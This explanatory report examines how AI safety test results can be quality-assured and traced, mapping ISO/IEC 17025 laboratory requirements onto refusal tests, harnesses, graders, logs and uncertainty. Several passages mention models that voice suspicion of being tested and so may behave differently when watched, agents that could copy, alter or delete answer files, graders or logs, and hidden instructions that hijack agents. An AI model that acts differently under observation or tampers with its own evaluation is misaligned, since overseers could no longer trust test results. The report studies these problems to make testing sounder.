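# Quality assurance and traceability of AI safety test results

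## What an AI testing laboratory produces and when its results can be trusted

AI safety testing measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves, where either could cause harm. A tester may check whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, whether a coding agent breaks into computers it has no permission to access, or whether safety filters withstand an attacker. The result is usually a number and an accompanying report. Quality assurance is the set of checks a laboratory makes to ensure that the procedure it describes produced the number. Traceability is the ability to follow the number back to its origin. Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials have long worked to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, but AI testing is much newer and its practices are still developing.

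Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% (± 0.73%). The company sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. This figure describes the model as programmers access it, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of a conversation). On the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, the same model scored 99.53% (± 0.08%). It therefore failed on about 53 harmful requests in a thousand without the system prompt and about five with it. Neither figure reflects the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in live use, such as real-time monitoring.

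To rely on either number, a reader has to know which configuration it describes, what the requests were, who or what judged the responses, and what the ± covers. It is harder to establish whether another laboratory would get the same figure and whether people who mean harm use the same methods as those used in the test.

### Who tests, and who acts on the results

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) belongs to a public collection of the company's own safety evaluations. Developers also hire outside firms, such as Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards.

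The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, are the most important government bodies here. They sometimes work together. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from Moonshot AI. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that writes shared guidance for testers.

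Independent research organisations such as METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research have also tested models for developers before release. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before it came out, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Commercial testers publish rankings of many models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index built from five evaluations, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* holds 78 model reports drawn from 17 benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that models do not see them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from running the same test.

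Readers may be unable to check test results even when the tester is independent of the developer. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford effort to standardise safety benchmarks, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that the wider community could not corroborate the results of METR, Apollo Research and similar evaluators. They also pointed out that the UK institute had published results for five unnamed models.

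The people who act on test results often cannot inspect them. Anthropic uses outside testers' findings in its risk judgements and launch decisions. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help users and decision-makers choose a model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmark scores shape release, funding and deployment. Regulators have an interest too, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

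### From request to report

Suppose a bank plans to offer its customers a chatbot and asks a laboratory to test whether it refuses harmful requests. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lays out a sequence of steps for automated capability tests. Refusal testing is outside its scope, but the order of steps fits the bank's case well enough.

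The laboratory first decides why it is testing and what it will measure. "Refuses harmful requests" is too loose, because someone still has to decide which harms count, whether a partial answer is a refusal, and what the test will leave out. If the test counts only refusals of harmful requests, a chatbot that refuses everything will score perfectly. To address this, Artificial Analysis also sends harmless requests on the same subjects and combines the two rates, with more weight on refusals of harmful requests.

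Next the laboratory defines the **system under test**, which may be the model alone or the model together with its tools and safeguards. For the bank, it should be the whole chatbot, including the system prompt and filters. A different purpose may require a different system. When testing Claude Opus 5 for biological and chemical capabilities, Anthropic ran several snapshots from training and a version with its harmlessness safeguards removed, then reported the highest score from each evaluation. That is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities, but it does not describe the product customers use. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs downloadable models locally without safety classifiers, so its ranking compares rather different kinds of system.

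A version number may not identify the tested system either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that METR tested an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Even an unchanged model can behave differently across hosting companies, because they may compress its weights or reduce the amount of text it can take in. Testers agree that they should examine whole systems as well as models on their own, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to do so among the unsettled problems.

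The **evaluation protocol** consists of the tasks, the wording of prompts, the settings, the number of trials and the scoring rules. A **task** is one question or problem, here a single harmful request, and a trial is one attempt at it. Designing a protocol includes **elicitation**, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows the capability it is meant to measure. For example, a laboratory testing what a determined attacker could extract from the chatbot will try many phrasings before it settles on one.

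If the laboratory tunes its elicitation phrasings on the same requests it later reports, the score shows how well those phrasings fit those requests and may not hold for others. The International Network therefore recommends separate sets: a handful of tasks for exploration, typically 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final run. CAISI likewise separated its data when it tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack agents, including the model GLM-5.2. It used a development set to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and route, then measured their success on a separate test set.

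Two pieces of software surround the model during the run. The **scaffold** is the prompts, tools and control loop that let the model act as an agent. A question-and-answer chatbot may have almost no scaffold, while one that can look up accounts and move money needs a lot. The **harness** runs the tasks, calls the model, records what happens and passes the outputs to the grader. Kirgis and colleagues note that the boundary between the two can be unclear because some benchmarks come with their own scaffold. The distinction still matters because a fault in the scaffold can make the agent perform worse, while a fault in the harness can produce a wrong measurement even when the agent performed well.

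The **grader** scores each output. It may be a fixed rule, a program, a person or another language model. For the bank's chatbot, a crude grader could search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it would wrongly count a response as a refusal if it opened with those words and then supplied the recipe. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and responses of that sort counted against it. A more lenient grader would have given the same responses a higher score. Where a language model does the grading, the International Network advises checking its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. The choice of grading model also matters. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, the model being tested judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended vulnerability.

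Everything that passes through the harness should be recorded in the **log**, the raw record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, responses from the environment, grading and metadata. A careful laboratory starts with small runs and reads some of the logs before starting the full run. It may find that the chatbot misread an instruction, or that the hosting company's server cut responses short. After these checks, it runs everything, combines the scores and writes the report. The laboratory also has to choose how to combine the scores. An average suits a bank concerned with ordinary customers, while the worst result across many attempts suits one concerned about a persistent attacker.

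### Five properties of a result

The same refusal test can illustrate the terms measurement specialists use for the quality of a result. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Agreement between results from the same laboratory under the same conditions | The laboratory reruns the test next morning and gets 95% where it had 94% |
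| Reproducibility | Agreement between results under changed conditions, such as another laboratory or harness | A second laboratory uses its own harness and gets 88% |
| Measurement uncertainty | The range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity measured | The report gives 94%, with a range of 92% to 96% |
| Construct validity | Whether a test measures the property it claims to measure | The grader counts every apology as a refusal, so the test measures politeness |
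| External validity | Whether a result obtained under test conditions holds in real use | The chatbot refuses single questions but gives way in the long conversations customers have |

Even repeatability isn't guaranteed when testing language models. They usually choose words with some randomness, and outputs can vary even when the tester sets it to zero, because a provider's servers process requests in varying batches.

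Some reports use ± for a standard error and others for a 95% confidence interval, so a report has to state which it means, as CAISI does when it labels its error bars as standard errors. Suppose a laboratory sends *n* independent requests, once each, and the chatbot refuses a share *p* of them. The standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in such a share, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 requests and a refusal rate of 95%, that is about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice as far on each side, about 1.4 points. On this simple model, the ± 0.73% on Anthropic's score would fit about 950 requests if it were a standard error and about 3,600 if it were a 95% interval. Sending more requests reduces chance variation but does not correct for a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

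Construct and external validity concern what anyone can justifiably infer from the score. Kirgis and colleagues describe two links, one from score to capability and one from capability to real-world usefulness and safety. They call the first link internal validity, which overlaps heavily with construct validity as defined here. The same test condition can weaken either link, depending on the claim. For example, a tight limit on how much text an agent may process undermines a test of its general hacking ability, because the limit stops the agent early. If the claim covers only the agent with that limit, the measurement is sound, but real attackers may not face the same limit.

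Unlike a water sample, an AI system may respond to signs that it is being tested, which threatens the external validity of the results. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic considers their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. Testers cannot rule out the problem by searching the logs for such suspicions, because a model may detect the cues without mentioning them.

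### Two meanings of traceability, and the limits of careful work

**Record traceability** is the ability to follow a reported figure back to the logs, versions, settings and people that produced it. For the 94.67%, someone with access would be able to retrieve every request and response, the exact grader, and the version of the test. Anthropic warns that scores for its older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates the evaluation, so a reader who compares figures across two cards may be comparing results from different versions of the test.

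**Metrological traceability** is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations linking a measurement to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step. A shop's scale is calibrated against a weight, which is calibrated against a more accurate weight, and so on up to a national laboratory's realisation of the kilogram. Measurements of refusal have no comparable reference. A laboratory can check its grader against expert labels, but those labels are considered opinions, and other experts might label the same responses differently. An AI laboratory can therefore have excellent record traceability and no metrological traceability for its main result. If it has only record traceability, its report should not use the word "traceable" in a way that suggests metrological traceability.

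Quality assurance and validity are also distinct. Quality assurance covers whether the laboratory followed its protocol, kept the logs and caught its errors. UK AISI records that members of the International Network agreed that quality assurance belongs in both the design and the results stages, even when resources are short. Validity concerns whether the test was the right one. A laboratory could run the apology-counting test without error, keep every log and get the same number ten times, and the bank would still learn nothing about how the system handles harmful requests. A well-chosen test run on a broken harness would be equally uninformative.

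### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Standards and guidance describe what experts and institutions think a laboratory should do, but they do not establish that laboratories follow them or that following them improves results. Published test reports give more direct evidence of practice because they show whether a laboratory disclosed its settings and uncertainty. However, if a detail is missing, the laboratory may not have recorded it or may have left it out of the report.

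Logs show directly how a score came about. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a few confirmed incidents are enough to show that an agent sometimes does something dangerous. To estimate how often it does so, an analyst needs a log-labelling method with known rates of false alarms and misses. Similarly, a published failure or correction proves that a certain fault can happen and may show which check caught it. Such reports cannot establish how often faults occur, because laboratories publish only the errors they notice and choose to disclose.

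Repeating a measurement within one laboratory shows how much results vary because of chance and unstable conditions, but it misses any error that every run shares. Comparing results between laboratories can expose some of those shared errors. A proficiency test is a planned comparison in which several laboratories test the same thing and an organiser judges each laboratory's result against a reference value or the group's results. Without a reference value, disagreement shows that the laboratory or method affects the result, but not which result is correct. In that case, laboratories may also agree only because they all used the same faulty grader.

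Accreditation is formal recognition by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to perform specified tests. It is evidence that assessors examined the laboratory's people, methods and records and found them adequate. Evidence that accredited laboratories produce more accurate AI results than others would have to come from comparing the two groups' results on the same systems.

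## What ISO/IEC 17025 requires and how far it fits AI tests

ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for how a laboratory chooses its methods, trains its staff, maintains its equipment and reports its results. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), applies to any organisation that tests or calibrates, whatever its size, and contains no test methods. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water and one that crushes concrete blocks follow the same clauses with different methods, and the wording does not exclude a laboratory that tests chatbots.

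The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 17025. According to ISO, laboratory experts from around the world developed the standard with 18 liaison organisations. National standards bodies then voted on the text. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024) puts the number of accredited testing laboratories at about 65,000, all of which must comply with the standard when they do accredited work.

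The standard is therefore good evidence of what careful laboratories have agreed to require of one another, but it does not show that a laboratory which complies will get the right answer. Accreditation bodies' publicity does not show this either. *Why leave your testing to chance?*, a leaflet from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, promises customers lower risk and lower costs, but it offers testimonials from three accredited laboratories and no comparison of error rates. The standard's examples are balances, reagents, dust and vibration, which is a further reason for caution when applying it to AI.

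### Competence in named tests

People often confuse ISO/IEC 17025 with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use ISO 9001, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 9001:2026*, and a bakery can hold the same certificate as a testing firm. The auditor checks that the organisation has a working system for managing quality but, as UKAS points out, need not evaluate a testing laboratory's technical competence. The 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 similarly stated that conformity to ISO 9001 "does not of itself demonstrate the competence of the laboratory". A customer who sees only an ISO 9001 certificate from an AI tester can infer that the firm manages its documents and audits itself, but not that its grader can recognise a refusal.

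ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO 9001 overlap on management. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), a clause-by-clause guide from Australia's accreditation body, explains that a laboratory can either follow the management clauses in ISO/IEC 17025 (Option A) or maintain an ISO 9001 system (Option B). Either way, it must also satisfy clauses 4 to 7, which include all the technical requirements. The latest revision of ISO 9001 is unlikely to change this arrangement, since ANSI describes the new edition as keeping the core framework. ISO announced a publication date of September 16, 2026 for that edition (Brunato, *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*).

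The **scope of accreditation** is the list of tests for which a laboratory is accredited, and the laboratory may not claim accreditation for any others. *Testing Laboratories*, from the American accreditation body IAS, describes the process. The laboratory names the tests and methods it wants in its scope, and assessors with the relevant technical knowledge examine its work. The laboratory must correct any failings before it receives accreditation.

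IAS already accredits laboratories for penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. If one of these laboratories measured how well an AI agent breaks into computers, much of its staff's knowledge would apply, but the work would fall outside its accredited scope because it would be assessing the attacker instead of the target. A buyer should therefore check the laboratory's list of accredited activities as well as its accreditation mark. The scope also excludes work that the laboratory regularly outsources, so an AI tester that always hires another firm to attack a model's safeguards could not claim accreditation for those attacks.

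### The requirements one by one

The table follows the standard's text and NATA's guide. Neither covers AI, so the last two columns are an interpretation. The clauses whose numbers begin with 8 apply to laboratories that choose Option A.

| Requirement and clause | What the laboratory must do | Equivalent in an AI evaluation | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality (4.1) | Keep commercial and financial pressure from compromising its work; look continually for risks and show how it limits them | Separate testers from people who gain by the launch; examine who pays and who grants access to the model | Directly |
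| Competence (6.2) | Set requirements for each job that affects results; authorise and monitor the people who do it | Name who may write tasks, change prompts, interpret logs and approve the report | Directly |
| Equipment (6.4) | Verify equipment, including software, before use; record versions; withdraw anything that gives doubtful results | Try the harness and grader on cases with known answers; record the version of each | Directly |
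| Metrological traceability (6.5) | Link results to a reference through a documented chain of calibrations | No accepted reference for the main quantities | Not yet |
| Method validation (7.2.2) | Show that a laboratory-made or modified method suits its intended use | Show that the tasks and grader measure the stated behaviour or capability | With changes for narrow claims; not yet for "dangerous capability" |
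| Handling of the system under test (7.4) | Identify it unambiguously, protect it and record any departure from the expected condition | Record a digital fingerprint of the model file, or the provider's identifier and dates, plus prompts and filters | Directly for files the laboratory holds; with changes for a model served over the internet |
| Technical records (7.5) | Keep enough information to repeat the work; preserve originals after any amendment | Keep logs, settings, versions, dates and the names of those responsible | Directly |
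| Uncertainty (7.6) | Identify the important contributions and evaluate them, or make a reasoned estimate | Consider the choice of tasks, random outputs, grader errors and elicitation | With changes |
| Monitoring the validity of results (7.7) | Watch for trends; use replicate tests, control materials and blind samples; compare with other laboratories | Rerun a fixed model; give the grader responses whose correct labels it does not have | With changes |
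| Reporting (7.8) | Give accurate, clear results and whatever a reader needs to interpret them | State the configuration, protocol, deviations and uncertainty beside the score | Directly |
| Nonconforming work (7.10) | Assess the significance, including for earlier work; notify the customer and recall results if necessary | After finding a harness fault, identify every score it affected | Directly |
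| Control of data (7.11) | Validate data systems and changes to them; prevent tampering and loss; check calculations | Test the code that combines scores; store logs beyond the agent's reach | With changes |
| Corrective action (8.7) | Deal with the cause of a failure and review whether the remedy worked | Repair the fault and rerun the case that exposed it | Directly |
| Internal audit (8.8) | Check at planned intervals that staff follow the system and that it meets the standard | Have a colleague follow a reported figure back to its logs | Directly |

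The eight requirements that transfer directly mostly concern how a laboratory conducts its work. An AI tester could adopt them now, without any advance in measurement science. The others depend more on what the laboratory measures.

Accreditation bodies can add requirements for a particular field without altering the standard. For example, the 2005 edition still left participation in proficiency tests optional, but NATA required it of its laboratories in a supplementary document. A supplement for AI tests could likewise specify how to identify a served model or when to revalidate a grader.

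#### Independence does not mean openness

The standard does not exclude a developer's own test team. Clause 4.1 notes that ownership, finances and contracts can threaten impartiality but do not necessarily do so. The developer would have to identify the risks and show how it limits them, perhaps by having its testers report to someone outside the product team. An outside evaluator can also have a conflict of interest if it depends on the developer's goodwill for early access to the next model.

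Accreditation would not necessarily make test reports public. Under clause 4.2, the laboratory must keep information from its work confidential unless the customer publishes it, the two agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. The laboratory must also tell the customer beforehand what it intends to publish. A developer could therefore commission an accredited test and keep an unwelcome result private, unless a separate agreement or the law required its release.

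#### A grading model counts as equipment

ISO/IEC 17025 lists software as equipment, so a language model used as a grader fits under clause 6.4. The laboratory has to verify the grader before use, record its version and take it out of service if it gives doubtful results. The laboratory must then check whether the fault affected earlier work. If another company hosts the grader, clause 6.6 on external services also applies, and the laboratory needs criteria for choosing that company and monitoring its performance. A human grader would fall under the rules on staff competence.

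These duties matter because the grader can change while the tasks stay the same. Suppose a laboratory switches to a newer grading model and the chatbots' refusal scores fall by three points. The laboratory cannot tell whether the chatbots got worse or the new grader is stricter until it runs both graders on the same stored responses.

#### Validation is harder than verification

The standard distinguishes verification from validation. In verification, a laboratory shows that it can perform a method to specified requirements. In validation, it shows that those requirements are adequate for the intended use. The standard gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Similarly, a tester whose protocol for testing refusals works for single questions in English should validate it again before using it for long conversations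 or another language.

According to NATA's guide, laboratories must validate methods they develop themselves and standard methods they use outside their intended scope. If they change a validated method, they must determine the effect of the change and repeat the validation where appropriate. AI testers often write and revise their own tasks, so they would frequently have to validate methods and check the effects of changes.

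Validating a test is manageable when the claim is narrow. A laboratory can compare its grader's verdicts with expert labels, then check that the test distinguishes a model trained to refuse from the same model before that training. Neither check would validate a claim that a model could not help a novice make a weapon. Validating that claim would require cases where someone already knew how much help a model gave, and such cases are rare and dangerous to create.

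Before testing begins, the standard also requires a laboratory to make sure it understands the customer's requirements (clause 7.1). Guidance on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise starts with the choice of objectives. Under the standard, the laboratory must also tell the customer if the method they request is inappropriate or outdated. An AI tester would have to do so if a developer requested a benchmark on which every recent model scores near 100%.

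#### Uncertainty affects the verdict

A laboratory cannot leave out uncertainty just because it is difficult to calculate. Clause 7.6 allows an estimate based on theory or practical experience where the test method rules out a rigorous evaluation. Many AI evaluations will need such an estimate, especially for grader errors.

When a customer wants a pass or fail verdict, the standard also requires the laboratory to agree with them in advance on a **decision rule**, which states how uncertainty affects the verdict. Suppose a bank requires its chatbot to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, and the laboratory measures 96% on 1,000 independent requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94.8% to 97.2%. The chatbot passes if the rule considers only the measured score, but fails if the rule requires the whole interval to lie above 95%.

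For a dangerous capability, the cautious rule instead compares the upper limit of the interval with the threshold. If a developer promises extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, a measured score of 48% with an interval of 44% to 52% should trigger them, because the upper limit is above 50%. In either case, the laboratory must document the rule and consider the risk attached to it. Agreeing on the rule beforehand prevents anyone from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the score.

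#### Checks continue after the method is in use

Clause 7.7 requires continuing checks because a sound method can drift. *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance from the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), repeats the requirement to record monitoring data so that trends can be detected. An AI laboratory could run the same downloaded model on the same tasks each week and plot its score. A sudden fall would point to the harness, the grader or the hardware, because the model file had not changed. The laboratory should then stop issuing results until it finds the cause. Clause 7.7 also requires comparison with other laboratories where possible, including through proficiency tests.

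NATA's guide lists sixteen items for an ordinary report, including the method, the dates of the work, any deviations and the person who authorised the results. Another is a statement that the results relate only to the item tested. In an AI report, this would discourage readers from applying one model snapshot's score to the version released later. The laboratory must also identify information supplied by the customer, such as a developer's assurance about which snapshot its servers were running, and add a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the results.

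The rules on opinions are equally useful. A laboratory may report both a result, such as "the agent completed 12 of 40 tasks", and an interpretation, such as "the agent poses little risk to well-defended companies", but it must mark the interpretation as an opinion, document its basis and let only authorised staff release it.

### Where an AI system is unlike a sample

A laboratory that tests water can label and store the sample, then test what remains if someone disputes the result. When a laboratory tests a model over the internet, it may have only a name and an address for the model, and the provider can change the model, its filters or its server settings while the name and address stay the same.

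The clauses on identification and external providers help somewhat. The laboratory can ask the provider to keep a version fixed and give notice of changes, though it may have no way to confirm that the provider did so. It can also run a small set of tasks at the beginning, middle and end of the test period. If the scores move by more than the usual variation between runs, it should investigate before combining results from the whole period. Stable scores do not rule out a change, because a change may affect behaviour that those tasks do not cover. Nobody can retest the model once the provider retires it.

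Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose a definition of reproducibility that suits systems of this kind. A tester would check whether the measured properties remain stable under controlled variation, without requiring identical outputs. The tester would fix the software versions and random seeds for a baseline, then vary conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the safety measurements change. Setting the baseline requires control over the model's software, which an outside laboratory often lacks. The white paper reports no trial of the procedure and leaves the acceptable thresholds to standards for each sector.

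Published tasks create a different problem, because a language model may learn the tasks and answers during training, and its score then partly reflects memory. Clause 7.2.1 recommends methods from standards, reputable technical organisations and scientific journals. Publication is useful in ordinary testing, where it does not change the sample, such as water, being tested. The clause on laboratory facilities covers contamination of the test by its surroundings, but here the method has contaminated the system under test, possibly months before the laboratory receives it.

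An AI laboratory can publish its procedure for writing and grading tasks while keeping the tasks private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks. It could allow some outside checking by letting a few other testers use the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. ISO/IEC 17025 requires labels on equipment that has a defined period of validity, and a laboratory could similarly give a set of tasks an expiry date. It could withdraw the set earlier if models do much better on the old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty. That difficulty is hard to judge without the scores of the models under suspicion, so human testers may have to provide the comparison.

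An agent may also interfere with its own test by copying, changing or deleting the files that hold the answers, the grader or the log, if it has access to them. The standard already requires measures against unauthorised access, tampering and unintended adjustments to equipment. These requirements apply to AI tests, but the laboratory must treat the system under test as a possible intruder. The harness should write logs where the agent cannot reach them, and grading should happen outside the agent's environment. Bisconti and Galisai recommend unalterable, time-synchronised logs with tamper detection, including a record of each tool call and its parameters.

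Neither those precautions nor any clause on data security can stop an agent from behaving differently because it suspects a test, so the problem is one for method validation. A laboratory could vary the cues that suggest a test and measure whether the behaviour changes, but it would learn only about the cues it thought to vary.

### Traceability without an agreed unit

Metrological traceability is the requirement that fits AI tests worst. Clause 6.5 requires the chain of calibrations to end, wherever possible, in the International System of Units (SI), which includes the kilogram and the metre.

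The case against traceability for AI starts with the lack of a common unit of measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) contrasts AI safety scores with temperature scales, which have physical anchors such as the freezing point of water. "Dangerous capability" has no comparable anchor. An agent may solve 60% of one set of hacking tasks and 60% of another, but the two figures are shares of different things, with no established conversion between them.

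The same paper reports that only 79 (38%) of the safety benchmarks it reviewed explicitly base their definitions or stand-in measures on an established framework, regulation or societal standard. It also describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which a benchmark's designers first turn an abstract idea of harm into scenarios or prompts, then turn the model's responses into a number. Calibrating the grader can improve the second step but cannot correct for poorly chosen scenarios.

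Other researchers are just as critical of present practice. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI evaluation as a collection of largely incommensurable practices with no general theory of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Both also call for better measurement, so they are better evidence that no adequate traceability chain existed when they appeared than that one is impossible.

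Metrologists already accept references outside the SI. Clause 6.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17025 permits them when a link to SI units is technically impossible. In a joint declaration, BIPM, OIML, ILAC and ISO, the international bodies for metrology, accreditation and standardisation, accept reference materials, reference measurement procedures, specified methods and consensus standards. Their examples include hardness scales and World Health Organization reference standards. A Rockwell hardness number indicates how deeply a specified point sinks into a material under a specified load. The procedure defines the quantity, so laboratories that follow it can compare their numbers.

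AI testers could define a quantity in the same way. They could report the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes under a fully specified protocol, rather than claim to measure "dangerousness". Three kinds of reference would help them check that their results are comparable.

**Reference tasks** have documented answers or outcomes that experts have agreed on. A laboratory can use them to check its harness and grader before every campaign. They work best where there is a correct answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluators sometimes have no ground truth and must use metrics that do not need it. In those cases, a reference label can record only expert opinion.

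A **reference model** is a fixed model that several laboratories can run, mainly to reveal differences between the laboratories. A laboratory's score can be written as *s* = *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the average score that perfect use of the agreed protocol would give, *b* is the laboratory's own bias and *e* is chance error. If *b* is the same for a new model and the reference model, subtracting one score from the other removes it. For example, if laboratory A measures 60% for the new model and 45% for the reference model, and laboratory B measures 52% and 37%, their scores for the new model differ by eight points, but both place it 15 points above the reference model.

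The comparison adds uncertainty. With 1,000 independent tasks for each model, laboratory A's two scores each have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and their difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The subtraction also fails to remove the laboratory's bias if that bias depends on the model. For example, if laboratory B's harness cuts off long answers, which only the new model produces, it might correctly measure 45% for the reference model but measure 48% instead of 60% for the new one. The reference check would show no error, even though the new model's score was 12 points too low.

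Medical laboratories face a similar problem when a link to SI units is impossible or inappropriate. In those cases, IAS's *Metrological Traceability Measurement Policy* (2026) requires them to compare their results with a widely used standard that everyone concerned has agreed on. Under the policy, a laboratory must also specify which commercial control material it used for blood-glucose tests, because these materials may not give equivalent results on different analytical systems. The equivalent for AI tests would be to name each reference model exactly and to use several that differ in style, answer length and ability. Their developers must also allow laboratories to keep copies, which favours models that anyone can download. As new systems improve, old reference models may become too weak to show how the harness handles a strong one.

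Human baselines let readers compare a model's score with human performance, not just with other models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes baselines as reference points that help put a system's performance in context. If trained security professionals complete 40% of a set of tasks in a working day and an agent completes 60%, a reader learns more than from the agent's score alone. However, the human score depends on whom the laboratory recruited, how it paid them, what tools they had and how long they worked, so another group could produce a different baseline without anyone making an error. A laboratory therefore has to document its human testers as carefully as its models, and report the uncertainty in their score too.

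Under clause 6.5.3, a specified method or consensus standard must be documented, accepted as fit for its intended use and supported by suitable comparisons. AI testers would need to agree on a protocol, run it in several laboratories and show that the remaining differences were small enough for the decisions that depend on the results. The results might then deserve to be called traceable to that protocol, but this would still be a narrower claim than most readers want, just as an engineer cannot determine from a hardness number whether a bridge will stand.

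To connect such a score with harm, researchers would have to compare it with what happens in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests converting benchmark scores into estimates of people's exposure to harm in deployment. This is more feasible for frequent failures, such as bad advice from a widely used chatbot, than for biological attacks. A tester may have thousands of examples of bad advice to check against its scores, but there are too few biological attacks to do the same.

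## The records an AI evaluation should leave

An AI laboratory without an agreed reference for its scores can still trace each score to the run that produced it if it kept the right records. Government evaluators have begun to publish advice on which records to keep. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

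### What the Network recommends keeping

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers an average score insufficient on its own and recommends that evaluators keep two kinds of complete log. The task log records what the system under test did. The grader log, which the Network calls a judge log, records how a language model assessed the system's outputs. For example, a laboratory with only the task log could see what a chatbot wrote but not why the grader counted it as a refusal.

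Alongside the logs, the laboratory should record the model version, the provider that served the model, the code commit and all relevant settings, including prompt templates and scoring rules. A commit is a saved state of the code, and its identifier shows exactly which program ran. The settings also include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The laboratory should document whether safeguards were on and, if its testers tried to get around them, what they tried and what happened.

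Each run needs a label marking it as a debugging run, a development run or the final run. Otherwise a colleague who opens the folder six months later could easily average a debugging run with the final one. The evaluation also needs a version number. The Network suggests the three-part numbers that programmers use, such as v1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts something, and the third when someone fixes a bug. Anthropic's warning that it routinely updates its refusal evaluation would be more useful with such numbers, because a reader could see which scores came from the same version.

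Elicitation produces many intermediate results, and laboratories will be tempted to discard most of them. The Network wants evaluators to record every change to the prompts or settings, why they made it, and how it affected the results. The record should include the settings they discarded. Suppose a laboratory tried forty prompts on one model and two on another, then reported that the first was better at hacking. Only the elicitation record would show that the laboratory had not tested the models equally.

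The record should also list which tasks were in the tuning set and which were in the final set, and explain why they were divided that way. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning as a starting point, but explains in a footnote that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more than the percentage. If a fault occurs during a run, the laboratory should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record any remedy.

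*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) covers a narrow part of AI safety testing. It excludes building new evaluations, interpreting results, red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), tests of agents, assessments by subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and open-world evaluations. Much of the testing for dangerous capabilities falls into these categories. The Network says its practices still apply to many agent tests, which raise further questions about scaffolds and isolated test environments. Its members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance, according to AISI.

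This advice comes from people who run evaluations, and the document does not compare laboratories that follow it with those that do not. It also does not specify which records a laboratory with little money should prioritize.

### How NIST, UK AISI and the European Union compare

The document most similar to the Network's is NIST AI 800-2, the US standards institute's draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. No final version appears to have replaced it, and the Network's July document still links to the January draft. The draft's practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate, develop or deploy AI.

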